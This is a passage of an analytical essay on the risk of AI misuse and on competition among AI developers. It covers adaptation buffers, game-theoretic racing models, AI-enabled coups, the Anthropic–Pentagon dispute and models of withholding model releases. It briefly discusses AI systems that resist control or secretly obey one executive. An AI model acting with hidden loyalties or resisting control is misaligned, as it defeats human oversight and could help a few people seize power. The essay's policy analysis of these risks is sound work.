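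Toner calls the lag between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cyberattacks, she suggests teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about the coming threats, putting the best models' abilities into ordinary security software before attackers get them, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. Much of this doesn't involve AI. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as sketches of the scale of effort needed.

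Companies can lengthen a buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, and Toner values the existing custom of keeping the newest models private until open equivalents appear months or years later. Researchers can also lengthen it by predicting a capability before anyone has it, so that work on defences starts sooner. In the calculation, a forecast six months ahead adds as much time as six more months of lead, and it doesn't require a careful company to be in front.

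Toner does not promise that this will work. Several threats might arrive at once, or infrastructure companies might be very hard to reform. A new technique might also suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer.

Some people expect the leader's newest models to provide most of the defense. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes an exchange in which Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, made this argument. He thought a small developer might release a dangerous open-weight model in 2028, but that by then far more capable systems would be able to find any terrorists using it, or limit the damage if they succeeded. The post replies that this seems to require worldwide surveillance within about two years, that no country could impose it alone, and that the danger from biology has appeared before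 the superintelligent defenders have. Toner thinks stronger models can help against weaker ones in some cases, but counts this as one part of using the buffer well.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a more systematic way to look for defences. They describe AI harm as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Refusals, filters and restrictions on release act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for measures that act on the remaining steps, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them.

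Adaptation can make dangerous use harder or less attractive (avoidance), stop an attempt from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). In one example, a terrorist group uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. International agreements that help police find and prosecute the group are a form of avoidance. Using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities is defence. Backup power for hospitals is a remedy, and it works equally well whichever company built the attacker's model.

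Societies then have to repeat a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this "resilience". Their nine recommendations include testing models before release, setting up incident reporting systems, funding defensive AI and releasing frontier models in stages so that everyone else has more time. Staged release depends directly on the leader's conduct. They do not estimate how well their examples would work, and they note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its harms.

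This approach has gained ground since 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* added resilience as a fourth main area of research because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would base the decision to publish a model on how much harm society could absorb at the time, so a release that was too dangerous one year might be acceptable later. It adds that open weights can strengthen defences by letting people build and run their own tools, provided that the defences improve faster than attackers do.

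Uren draws a harsher conclusion from the spread of open-weight models. He calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a time when everyone has a model like Mythos on their desk. His advice on preparation resembles Toner's, but he gives little weight to delay. Keeping these models from bad actors even temporarily may help if defenders are repairing software quickly.

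### Changing what followers do

People who want a careful developer in the lead can reasonably answer the weakest-link argument by pointing out that the follower may become more careful. A delay gives laws, industry norms and better safeguards time to change what it does. Suppose that during the five-month lead, a new law makes the careless developer withhold its model for another year. Attackers then get the capability after 17 months rather than five, and if D is 60 months, exposure falls from 55 months to 43. If the developer adopts safeguards that work, its model adds no exposure.

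In Varian's analysis of the weakest-link case, making people pay for the failures they cause doesn't generally produce enough care. A court has to set a standard of due care and charge the losses to anyone who falls below it. Each person then has a reason to meet the standard if the others do. Adler proposes something similar for AI, with mandatory tests for models trained with large amounts of data or computing power, and perhaps a minimum testing period so that no company gains by rushing. He separates finding safe practices from "the adoption problem" of getting every relevant developer to use them. A careful leader can do much of the work of finding safe practices by itself, but governments are needed to get every relevant developer to adopt them.

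Safeguards for open-weight models may also improve. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk at the research organization FAR.AI, Stephen Casper argues that existing methods can meaningfully reduce these models' risks. Bernardi and colleagues note that some measures, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model, are harder for users to undo than others. If such methods become cheap and reliable, a developer could publish its model's weights without becoming the one that sets the risk.

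Timing limits how much this can achieve. California's governor vetoed one AI safety bill in September 2024. California and New York have since adopted rules, but those rules cannot bind a developer in another country. Adler therefore wants the United States and China to agree on limits, as countries have done for chemical weapons, since neither gains if terrorists acquire biological ones. That could easily take longer than five months. Nobody can recall open weights, so a rule that takes effect a month after their release can affect only later releases. Persuading every capable developer is also most likely to work soon after the leader's discovery, when there may be two or three of them, and becomes less likely to work as costs fall and more companies catch up.

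## The case that competing for the lead raises the risk

A developer may be less careful when its rivals are close, because a narrow lead makes it harder to accept the safety tax that Karnofsky described. Critics of racing conclude that competing for the lead makes every developer less careful, including the winner. Even Amodei concedes that leading speeds up the field.

### A race in which safety costs speed

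*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry, though it concerns an accident with the first very powerful AI rather than misuse. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the AI first, so precautions hold a team back. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

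Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it dislikes another team winning. Enmity ranges from 0, for a team that does not mind who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's founders feared that Demis Hassabis might use advanced AI to create a dictatorship. A team that sincerely believes this about a rival has high enmity, even if it bears no malice and cares a great deal about safety.

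Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the next team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level more than Δ lower. Its expected payoff from doing so is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Cutting corners therefore pays the follower if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e

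The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without tempting the follower to overtake it. If it chose a higher level, the follower would cut corners and win. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of Δ = 0.3 and e = 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If e rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If e stays at 0.6 but the lead doubles to 0.6, safety rises to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to zero. These numbers are not forecasts, and a lead of 0.3 does not correspond to any number of months. They are consistent with Karnofsky's view that a lead can let a developer do more safety work, but they also show how fear of losing can use up the lead.

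### Whose enmity matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume every team has the same enmity, though they mention in a footnote that it could vary. If it does, the e in Δ/e is the follower's enmity, because it comes from the follower's decision about whether to cut corners. The leader's own enmity doesn't matter, because whatever safety level the follower chooses, the leader can win with a level Δ higher, and it prefers that to losing even if it hardly minds a rival's success.

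The table below takes this one step beyond their paper, for a lead of 0.3.

| Leader's enmity | Follower's enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0% |

A tolerant leader that wants to win can be only as safe as a hostile follower allows. When the same two teams swap places, as in the last two rows, the danger disappears because the hostile leader knows that the tolerant follower will not cut corners to overtake it. This is a poor argument for putting a hostile developer in front, because every team in the model fears a disaster equally and is as careful as its lead allows, whereas a careless developer might use a comfortable lead for something other than safety. But it does mean that a leader's values alone are not enough to predict how careful it will be.

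The leader can avoid the limit if it is willing to lose. Suppose a leader with enmity 0.3 publicly commits to complete safety before a follower with enmity 1 chooses its own level. The follower then has to lower its safety to just under 0.7 to win, so the chance of disaster is about 30%, instead of the 70% that results when the leader competes to stay ahead. The leader also does better by its own standards, with a payoff of about 0.49 instead of 0.3.

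That result depends on the follower fearing disaster as much as the leader does. If the follower would take no precautions anyway, stepping aside would make a disaster certain, which resembles Karnofsky's reason for staying in the race. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that a state chooses less safety when its rival fears disaster less than the state does. They assume that autocracies fear disaster less than democracies do, but the reasoning applies to any two developers that fear disaster to different degrees.

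The leader's identity can still matter if followers would mind losing to one company less than to another. Suppose a follower has enmity 1 toward most leaders but only 0.6 toward a company that accepts outside inspection and promises to share its gains. With a lead of 0.3, that company can choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.3. A leader facing enmity 1 would need a lead of 0.5 to be equally safe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. A careful developer that describes its rivals as a menace may increase enmity.

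### More competitors

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues show this most simply for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, with every value equally likely. A high μ means that the race depends more on skill than on taking risks. With n teams, each chooses

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race to build AI in which teams can gain speed by taking fewer safety precautions. Suppose that capability matters as much as safety in deciding who wins, that no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, and that each team values a rival's safe win half as much as its own. Two teams then choose complete safety, but five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, on a scale from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety falls because a team suffers from its own carelessness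 only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them.

When teams know one another's capabilities, extra competitors tend to shrink the leader's margin. If μ = 1, the average gap between the top two is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risks, and at high values of μ extra competitors can help by making a weak winner less likely. Consistent with the main result, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

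This bears on whether a careful company should join or leave the race. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and all have enmity 1. The leader's safety equals its lead over the second developer, which is 0.2. If the second developer drops out, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. If the leader drops out instead, the new leader's safety is 0.3. Either departure helps, but the second developer's helps more. By the same arithmetic, even a well-intentioned company does harm if it enters just behind the leader and badly wants to win.

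Karnofsky would object that people who leave one company go to work for another. If the second developer closed and its staff raised the third developer's capability from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader would face the same competition as before. If the third developer also cared less about disasters, the leader would have to be less safe than before. The model supports leaving the race only if the remaining companies do not simply absorb the departing company's staff and customers.

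### What rivals know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. In a race between two teams with enmity 1 and μ (how much the race rewards skill) of 1.5, the chance of disaster is 25% if neither team knows any capabilities, 50% if each knows only its own, and about 52% if both know everything. Complete ignorance is always safest in their model, but which of the other two cases is worse depends on enmity and μ.

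Emery-Xu and colleagues change the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so in their model a weaker state sometimes gets there first. If a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

The number m measures how decisive the race is. If state 1 is ahead by 0.1, it wins 50% of the time when m = 0, 62% when m = 5 and more than 99% when m = 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

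In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states that learn they are far apart in the race have less reason to compete, but states that learn they are close may drastically cut safety to win. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is decisive enough. In the example they plot, full information becomes more dangerous than private information when m, the measure of decisiveness, passes about 6.

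The paper illustrates both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the United States believed it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles and hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. Better information might have prevented the rush. The launch of Sputnik, however, showed that the contest in space was close, and President Eisenhower gave a delayed American satellite project new priority. The model did not predict these cases in advance, so they show that both effects are plausible, but not how often each occurs.

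In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their rivals more of this kind of information by publishing their pretraining losses. Whether that makes the race safer depends partly on how decisive the companies think the race is. A developer a few months behind can still sell a good product, which suggests that m is low. But if developers expect AI to speed up AI research so much that a small lead soon becomes permanent, they will behave as though m were high.

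### Followers with something to gain

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead always makes the leader safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found an exception in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft. In their model, each side gradually learns more about a technology and decides whether to use it now, wait until it understands the dangers better, or use a weaker version that it understands well. The most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning and the highest chance of causing a disaster. These disasters include a weapon of mass destruction reaching terrorists, which makes the model more relevant to misuse.

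A follower that is far behind tends to wait, since cutting corners gives it little chance of winning. A follower that draws level can also be somewhat cautious, because it now understands the technology better. The danger comes from a follower that is behind but capable enough to win by cutting corners, and very unwilling to lose. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting across the course. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race also made more unsafe choices when they fell behind.

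If this is right, a careful leader could make the world less safe by lengthening its lead, at least until the follower gives up. Stafford and colleagues find this effect only when enmity between the rivals is high and the follower's less advanced technology works well. When enmity is lower, a race with a clear leader is safer than a tie.

They also found that safety research can increase the risk. In one of their examples, with enmity of 0.3, both sides always use their most powerful technology if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Just above 17%, the follower waits until it catches up. A safety improvement that lowered the chance from just above 17% to just below it would lead the follower to gamble instead of waiting, and the total risk would rise. Larger improvements eventually reduce the total risk, because both sides are already gambling and each attempt becomes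 safer.

### Whether self-interest can stop a race

Companies may also hold back because they fear a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily as researchers learn more and institutions prepare. When the more capable firm exceeds the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

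If that risk is low enough, the only stable outcome is a race. At intermediate levels, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If the risk is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Faster progress in safety and greater patience both make restraint easier.

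Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If rivals see a new capability only when a firm releases it, the firm can build a larger lead before they respond. Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react. When firms can respond over time, they can use information about each other to check that both are keeping a bargain. Publishing the state of a company's unreleased models might therefore help sustain an existing bargain but provoke a race if there isn't one.

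### The argument against racing to AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is their term for AI that can act on its own over long periods and is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They take the case for racing to rest on four premises:

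1. Someone could build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI when its competitors do not would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
3. Every country's security depends on who gains that advantage.
4. Another country is racing already, or probably will.

They first grant all four and argue that a race would still do more harm than its supporters admit. It would leave less time to deal with several dangers, including AI that resists control, people who use AGI to seize power, and a war to stop a rival from getting it first. Making AI obey its developers would solve only the problem of control. Laws and agreements between countries would have to deal with much of the rest, and those take time. Racing also makes safety research less useful, since a test that finds a danger helps only if the developer can stop. And if development goes twice as fast,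 researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of an AI race would dominate other countries. To do so, it might need to be many generations ahead, and its rivals could steal its models, copy them by distillation or sabotage its data centers. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leading country could get far ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its systems.

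They also deny that a rival's decision to race is fixed, since a country that races gives others a reason to do the same. In 2025 they could not say that a race to AGI had begun, because there was too little government investment and too much open publication and movement of staff. They recommend agreements on safe development, with ways to verify and enforce them. They are less sure about threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects, because the threat could lead to war.

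They summarize the argument by changing the payoffs in a simple game between two countries. They warn that the ranking of the payoffs matters more than their size.

| What happens | Case for racing | After adding the dangers | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
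| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second-to-last column still favors racing. If the other country holds back, a country does equally well by racing or holding back, but if the other country races, it does better by racing too. The case for holding back therefore depends on the gains from cooperation in the last column. If those numbers are right, holding back is better when the chance that the other country will also hold back is more than one in three. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

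The strongest objection to this case is that a rival may race whatever anyone else does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain of this, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. But the objection still applies if a country merely thinks cooperation is unlikely. A grave shared danger will not always deter a rival either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that governments will remove safeguards if they regard coming second as infinitely bad. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this corresponds to very high enmity, although they do not consider values above 1.

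In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should race to build a healthy lead so that it could slow down at the most dangerous moment, use some of its advantage to work on safety, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, he wanted Δ to be large enough that the leader could take precautions and still stay ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that his plan assumes China would neither start a war to prevent American dominance nor reject the terms it was later offered. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration had shown little interest in using a lead for safety.

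These objections weaken Aschenbrenner's plan more than they weaken his basic point that a long lead gives its holder room for caution. A leader that already has such a lead should probably use it as he suggests. It is harder to know whether trying to gain one would instead produce two frightened rivals, neither far ahead of the other. That depends on how the rival responds, which can't be determined from any of these payoff tables.

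### From accidents to misuse

Many of these conclusions apply to misuse because safeguards also take time. A company that fears a rival's launch may release a model before testers have finished trying to get past its filters, and attackers may then find weaknesses the testers missed. The finding about safety research also holds here, since a partly effective filter could increase misuse if it leads a company to sell a model it would otherwise have kept private.

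But many safeguards against misuse take effect after a company has trained its model. Filtering requests and vetting customers may reduce sales without slowing research. A developer can therefore compete hard to build the strongest model and still withhold it from the public. Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race does not allow for this. For misuse by customers, competition to release products matters more than competition to build them. The two are hard to separate in practice because sales help pay for the next model.

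The effect of racing on security is less clear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. They report that observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and that a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to get them to four or five. A company in a hurry might postpone the longer work needed to reach those levels. But a company that wants to stay ahead also has a selfish reason to prevent theft, which could quickly erase its lead.

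Competition can also lead developers to reach the dangerous threshold sooner, leaving defenders less time to prepare. Armstrong and colleagues' model omits this effect because nothing in it depends on the date. Fudenberg and Koh's model captures it better because its safety threshold rises over time. In their model, the risk also persists during a pause if capabilities are already too high, much as a dangerous open-weight model remains available after its developer stops work.

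The assumption that only the winner's precautions matter does not carry over to misuse. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it in an extension that makes overall safety a weighted average of both sides' precautions. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because it gets only part of the benefit of its own care. When neither side knows its capability and enmity is 1, giving the loser's precautions the same weight as the winner's halves each side's safety, unless it would otherwise have reached the maximum. Even an average is too optimistic for misuse, because an attacker can choose the less safe developer. If the two safety levels are 0.9 and 0.1, the attacker can face 0.1 rather than the average of 0.5.

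A misuse catastrophe also might not hurt developers as much as the models assume. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms restrain themselves because a disaster would end both firms' profits. But an engineered epidemic could kill millions of people and leave most AI companies in business, especially those whose models the attackers had not used. Fear of misuse is therefore a weaker reason for a company to slow down than fear of losing control of its own AI, unless courts, customers or governments penalize the company.

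Following the advice to keep rivals ignorant can also increase the risk of misuse. News of a dangerous capability may encourage competitors to hurry, but hospitals, software companies and governments also learn from it what to prepare for.

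## The case against relying on a single leader

Hospitals, software companies and governments can prepare for a dangerous capability only if the developer that has it tells them about it and, in many cases, lets them use it. When one developer is far ahead, its executives make both decisions for everyone else. Some critics object to this however careful the executives are, arguing that the leader, or a government with power over it, could become the attacker. They also argue that keeping a model from the public may hinder defenders more than it does the most determined attackers.

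### Seizing power with AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a few people, or even one, might use AI to take over a country. Today, a coup needs soldiers and a dictator needs officials, any of whom may refuse to help. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this check if they obeyed only one person. Some might be openly loyal to that person, while others might appear to serve an army or a ministry but secretly obey an executive at the company that built them. A small group could also keep exclusive access to the systems that are best at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

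Ordinary caution can make this last danger worse. A company that refuses to sell a model because it is too good at hacking still has the model. It may restrict access among its own staff, but a chief executive can demand an exemption. *AI Integrity* (2026) adds that senior leaders face weaker checks than other insiders, partly because they can often override security controls. If the company is far ahead, outside auditors looking for secret loyalties may have to rely on weaker AI than the company has.

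Forethought thinks the risk is significantly higher with one leading project than with several of similar ability, and it worries most about a project with a long lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a long lead makes the leader safer. Both can be right, because a long lead gives the leader time to prevent accidents but also leaves nobody able to resist if the leader has bad intentions.

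A coup would not necessarily cause mass deaths. Forethought fears that a ruler who no longer needed human supporters could commit atrocities and stay in power indefinitely. Its scenarios depend on AI much more capable than the models of 2025, and several also depend on armies that have replaced soldiers with machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing power would be concentrated is not enough to establish a catastrophe, because one must also explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Forethought explains this fairly well for a country with an automated army, but less well for one whose soldiers can still refuse an order.

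The main proposed remedies are to share powerful capabilities among several independent institutions, to buy military AI from more than one supplier, and to avoid merging AI development into a single national project. Governments that fear coups have long divided armed force between rival organizations for a similar reason. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) warns that dividing control of AI works only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. For example, three companies might be less independent than they look if they depend on the same data centers.

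Sharing a capability among a few institutions is very different from letting everyone have it. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos spread to rivals and open models, smaller groups will be able to disrupt a country when doing so helps them seize power.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* also notes that democracies now decline more often through elected leaders gradually accumulating power than through coups. If so, a government's power over an AI company may matter more than the ambitions of the company's executives.

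### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over who decides how the military may use a leading model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance that AI would make possible.

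On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

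The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The court found that Anthropic had no means of doing so. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. This also means Anthropic's two restrictions were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic might never have known if the Pentagon had broken them.

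In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues the government's side for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of technology the military depends on. This is a serious objection to relying on a careful company, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The objection is weaker where the law lags behind the technology, as Anthropic complained it did on surveillance.

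The courts have disagreed. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case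 Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

The dispute was over what a contract should permit, not over a planned atrocity, so it is only indirect evidence about catastrophic misuse. It does show that a leader's refusal may achieve little when rivals are willing to take its place. Yet those rivals also gave Anthropic some protection. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers, so he could replace Claude instead of seizing it. A government that depended on a single developer would have had a much stronger reason to compel it.

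### Whom restriction delays

The second argument against relying on a single leader is that withholding a model may not stop attackers outside the company. A state agency or a criminal organization may be able to steal the model, copy it by distillation, buy access through an intermediary, or use a foreign equivalent, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program usually can't. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically.

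In the model, each group that lacks access to a withheld model waits a random time for an adequate substitute. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it has one by time t is

1 − exp(−λt)

Commey sets the rate at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The rate is close to zero for opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not go to much trouble to find one. If the developer publishes the model immediately, every group's chance of having it rises to 100%. The table shows the position after one year.

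| Group | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | Added by immediate publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 12.6 months | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 17.1 months | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunists | Very long | About 0% | About 100 points |

Restriction favors whichever group finds substitutes faster, because that group spends more time with the capability while the other goes without. With Commey's rates, sophisticated attackers have a modest advantage, getting a substitute before defenders about 58% of the time.

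Attackers' and defenders' waits for a capable model will often be linked, but the comparison treats them as independent. If Moonshot publishes a model as capable as the one Anthropic is withholding, both groups can download it the same day. Attackers keep an advantage only if they use methods that defenders would not, such as theft, or can put the same model to use sooner.

Even if attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, the developer shouldn't necessarily publish. One reason, shown in the last row of the table, is that publication adds most to the group that could not have got the model otherwise. For an engineered disease, that group might include a lone person who wants to kill as many people as possible. The same model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is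 five times as useful to attackers. Publication then adds slightly more to the attackers' capability than to the defenders'.

Commey compares four policies for a model: keeping it under the developer's control, giving chosen defenders early access before publishing it, publishing it immediately with safeguards, and publishing it with few restrictions. Under his starting assumptions, early access for defenders narrowly beats immediate publication with safeguards. But across 2,048 combinations of 13 assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards is best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, continued developer control in 18%, and publication with few restrictions in 7%.

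These percentages don't measure how likely each policy is to be right, because they depend on the range of values that Commey tried. When he widened the ranges, the share of cases favoring continued control rose to 32%. The results are more useful for showing which assumptions change the answer. The share favoring control was 25% in the quarter of cases with the slowest sophisticated attackers and 13% in the quarter with the fastest. It was about 3% in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38% in the quarter with the most. If opportunistic misuse is severe enough, or publishing does enough permanent harm, control is best however fast sophisticated attackers move. This could justify publishing a model that is good at finding software flaws while withholding one that is good at designing viruses.

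A developer deciding whether to release a model may choose differently from someone who cares about everyone's welfare. Commey points out that withholding a model protects a company's subscription income whether or not it gives defenders any useful time. Publishing can be just as selfish, since it may undercut a competitor while strangers are harmed by any misuse. A leader's claim that it is withholding a model for safety therefore needs evidence about who is using the time and for what.

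### The chance of a head start

A careful leader can let defenders use a model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing, its program to help selected organizations secure their software. But a bank that uses the model to find a flaw is still exposed until it installs a fix.

Suppose a leader gives chosen defenders its model today and will publish it in τ years. They gain a true head start only if their protection is working before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, so that deployment takes 1/μ years on average, and let λ be the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute. For any moment t, the probability density of defenders finishing then is μ × exp(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is exp(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every moment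 from 0 to τ gives the chance of a head start:

∫₀^τ μ × exp(−μt) × exp(−λt) dt = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first part of the answer, μ/(μ+λ), is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the leader never published. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes before the leader publishes.

This example uses Commey's rate of 0.95 for attackers and a half-year window. If deployment takes six months on average, μ is 2 and the chance of a head start is 0.68 × 0.77, or about 52%. If deployment averages five years, μ is 0.2 and the chance is 0.17 × 0.44, or about 8%. The table adds a faster deployment and two longer windows.

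| Average time to deploy | Published after half a year | Published after two years | Never published |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Six months | 52% | 68% | 68% |
| Five years | 8% | 16% | 17% |

When defenders are slow, even a leader that never publishes its model can raise their chance of a head start only from 8% to 17%, because attackers usually find a substitute first. Cutting defenders' deployment time from five years to six months raises that chance from 8% to 52% without lengthening the window. A leader that wants its restraint to matter should therefore put much of its effort into helping defenders finish sooner, for instance by paying for repairs.

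The formula describes one typical deployment, so 52% doesn't mean that a country's hospitals would be safe about half the time. The leader may have chosen a hundred organizations and left out ten thousand that need the same protection. Commey also leaves out repairs that don't work and the possibility that one of the chosen defenders leaks the model. On the other hand, the formula counts late protection as a failure, even though a defence that starts working a month after attackers get the capability is far better than one that takes another four years.

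### The case for wide access

Many defenders will never be on a leader's list, and some advocates of open weights think nobody should need to be. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of people building AI that no large company would have built for them. A broadcaster in New Zealand makes speech models for te reo Māori under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says these groups asked nobody's permission and could not have rented what they needed. He compares the present to the time when one company tried to own the "front door" to the web, which is why Mozilla exists. Mozilla has an obvious interest in openness, but a group that can run its own copy of a model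 does have a protection that customers lack, because the developer cannot raise its price, read its requests or cut it off.

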